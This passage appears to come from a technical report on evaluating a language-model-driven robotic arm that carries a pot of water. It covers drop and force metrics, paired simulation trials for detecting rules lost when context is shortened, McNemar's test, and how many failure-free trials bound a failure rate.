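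Suh and colleagues count a drop only when the robot loses an established grasp and the object then falls more than 5 cm within 0.1 s. This distinguishes a falling pot from one the arm is setting down, but it would miss a pot that tips and spills without leaving the gripper. Weighing the pot before and after each trial would detect such spills.

Force thresholds vary widely between studies. Liu and Thapa Magar count anything above 150 N as a violation, while Joy's limit for a violent collision is 3,000 N, set above the forces of a normal grasp in that simulator. An impact of 2,900 N, about the weight of 300 kg, would be a violation under the first limit but not the second. The tester should therefore report the peak force as well as the number of violations. Joy counts continuous contact as one incident, because at 240 readings a second, a collision lasting half a second would otherwise count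 more than 100 times.

Time to detection and needless stops belong side by side in the results, because either number alone can make a bad timeout look good.

Each trial also needs to start from the same conditions. The arm should return to its starting pose with the same amount of water in the pot, and its monitors should run normally for a while before the next fault. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026), which measures how quickly software detects crashed computers, similarly resets its detectors after every crash and lets them warm up before the next.

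### Testing lost context with paired trials

To find lost context, the tester has to look at the planner's decisions instead of its timing. In *paired trials*, the tester gives the same physical state to two versions of the planner, one with full context and one with shortened context. Comparing separate sets of runs is a weak test because the pot, the people and the camera view may also differ.

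In simulation, the tester runs the job until the arm is carrying the pot, then saves the complete state and makes three copies. In the first, the planner continues with its full context. In the second, it has only the context left after truncation or compaction. In the third, it has that shortened context plus the missing rule. A simulated cook steps up to the line in all three. If the planner sends the pot across the line only in the second copy, the missing rule is very likely the cause.

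Liu and Thapa Magar used the same initial states and the same random noise in every condition of their delay tests. Dokme and colleagues restored a fresh copy of each software task and verified it before the model acted. The arm's tester should do both and repeat each trio several times, because a language model may answer the same input differently.

A real kitchen can't be copied exactly, but a tester can still compare the planners' first decisions exactly on real hardware. The arm holds the pot still while each planner receives the same camera image and proposes its next action, and the lower layer carries out none of the proposals. To compare what happens after that decision, the tester has to recreate the scene for each run, using marked positions and a measured amount of water, and run the conditions in random order.

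Only the pairs whose results differ help show whether shortening the context matters. Suppose that in 12 of 100 pairs the planner breaks the rule only with shortened context, and in 2 it breaks the rule only with full context. If shortening made no difference, these 14 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven as about 1.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Joy used this test to compare a language-model planner with a scripted one over 75 pairs. The planners' results differed in 15 pairs, and in all 15 the injector had corrupted the language model's output.

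Scoring should continue until the job ends. In one group of Dokme and colleagues' tasks, 10 of 57 runs that had corrected a mistake later undid the correction. Likewise, the arm might wait at the line on one trip and cross it on the next.

### How many trials are enough

If an arm fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

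*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a dropped pot, the builder can say with 95% confidence that the drop rate is below about 1% under the tested conditions. One drop in those 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Small tests give much weaker evidence. For several faults, Joy's arm succeeded in all five runs, but with so few runs, the published 95% intervals extend down to a success rate of 56.6%.

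The trials also have to be independent. When Joy commanded positions that the arm couldn't reach, the five runs at each setting ended with identical placement errors because the planner, the scene and the physics were deterministic. Five such runs provide about as much information as one. The arm's tester should vary the pot's position, the amount of water, the lighting and the moment of the fault.

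Spreading 300 trials over the plan's 30 combinations leaves ten for each. The 1% bound then applies only to the mixture, and the bound for a single combination, such as a crash during pouring, is still 26%. Reaching 1% for every combination takes 9,000 trials without a failure. That would take a little over four days at the 87 runs an hour that Hübel and colleagues achieved in their simulator, or 750 hours on a real arm that needs five minutes per trial. It is sensible to run all 30 combinations in simulation and save the hardware trials for the ones that look worst or depend most on brakes, grip and liquid.

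If the builder later replaces only the language model, the measured stopping distances should still be valid, but all the paired context trials have to be repeated.
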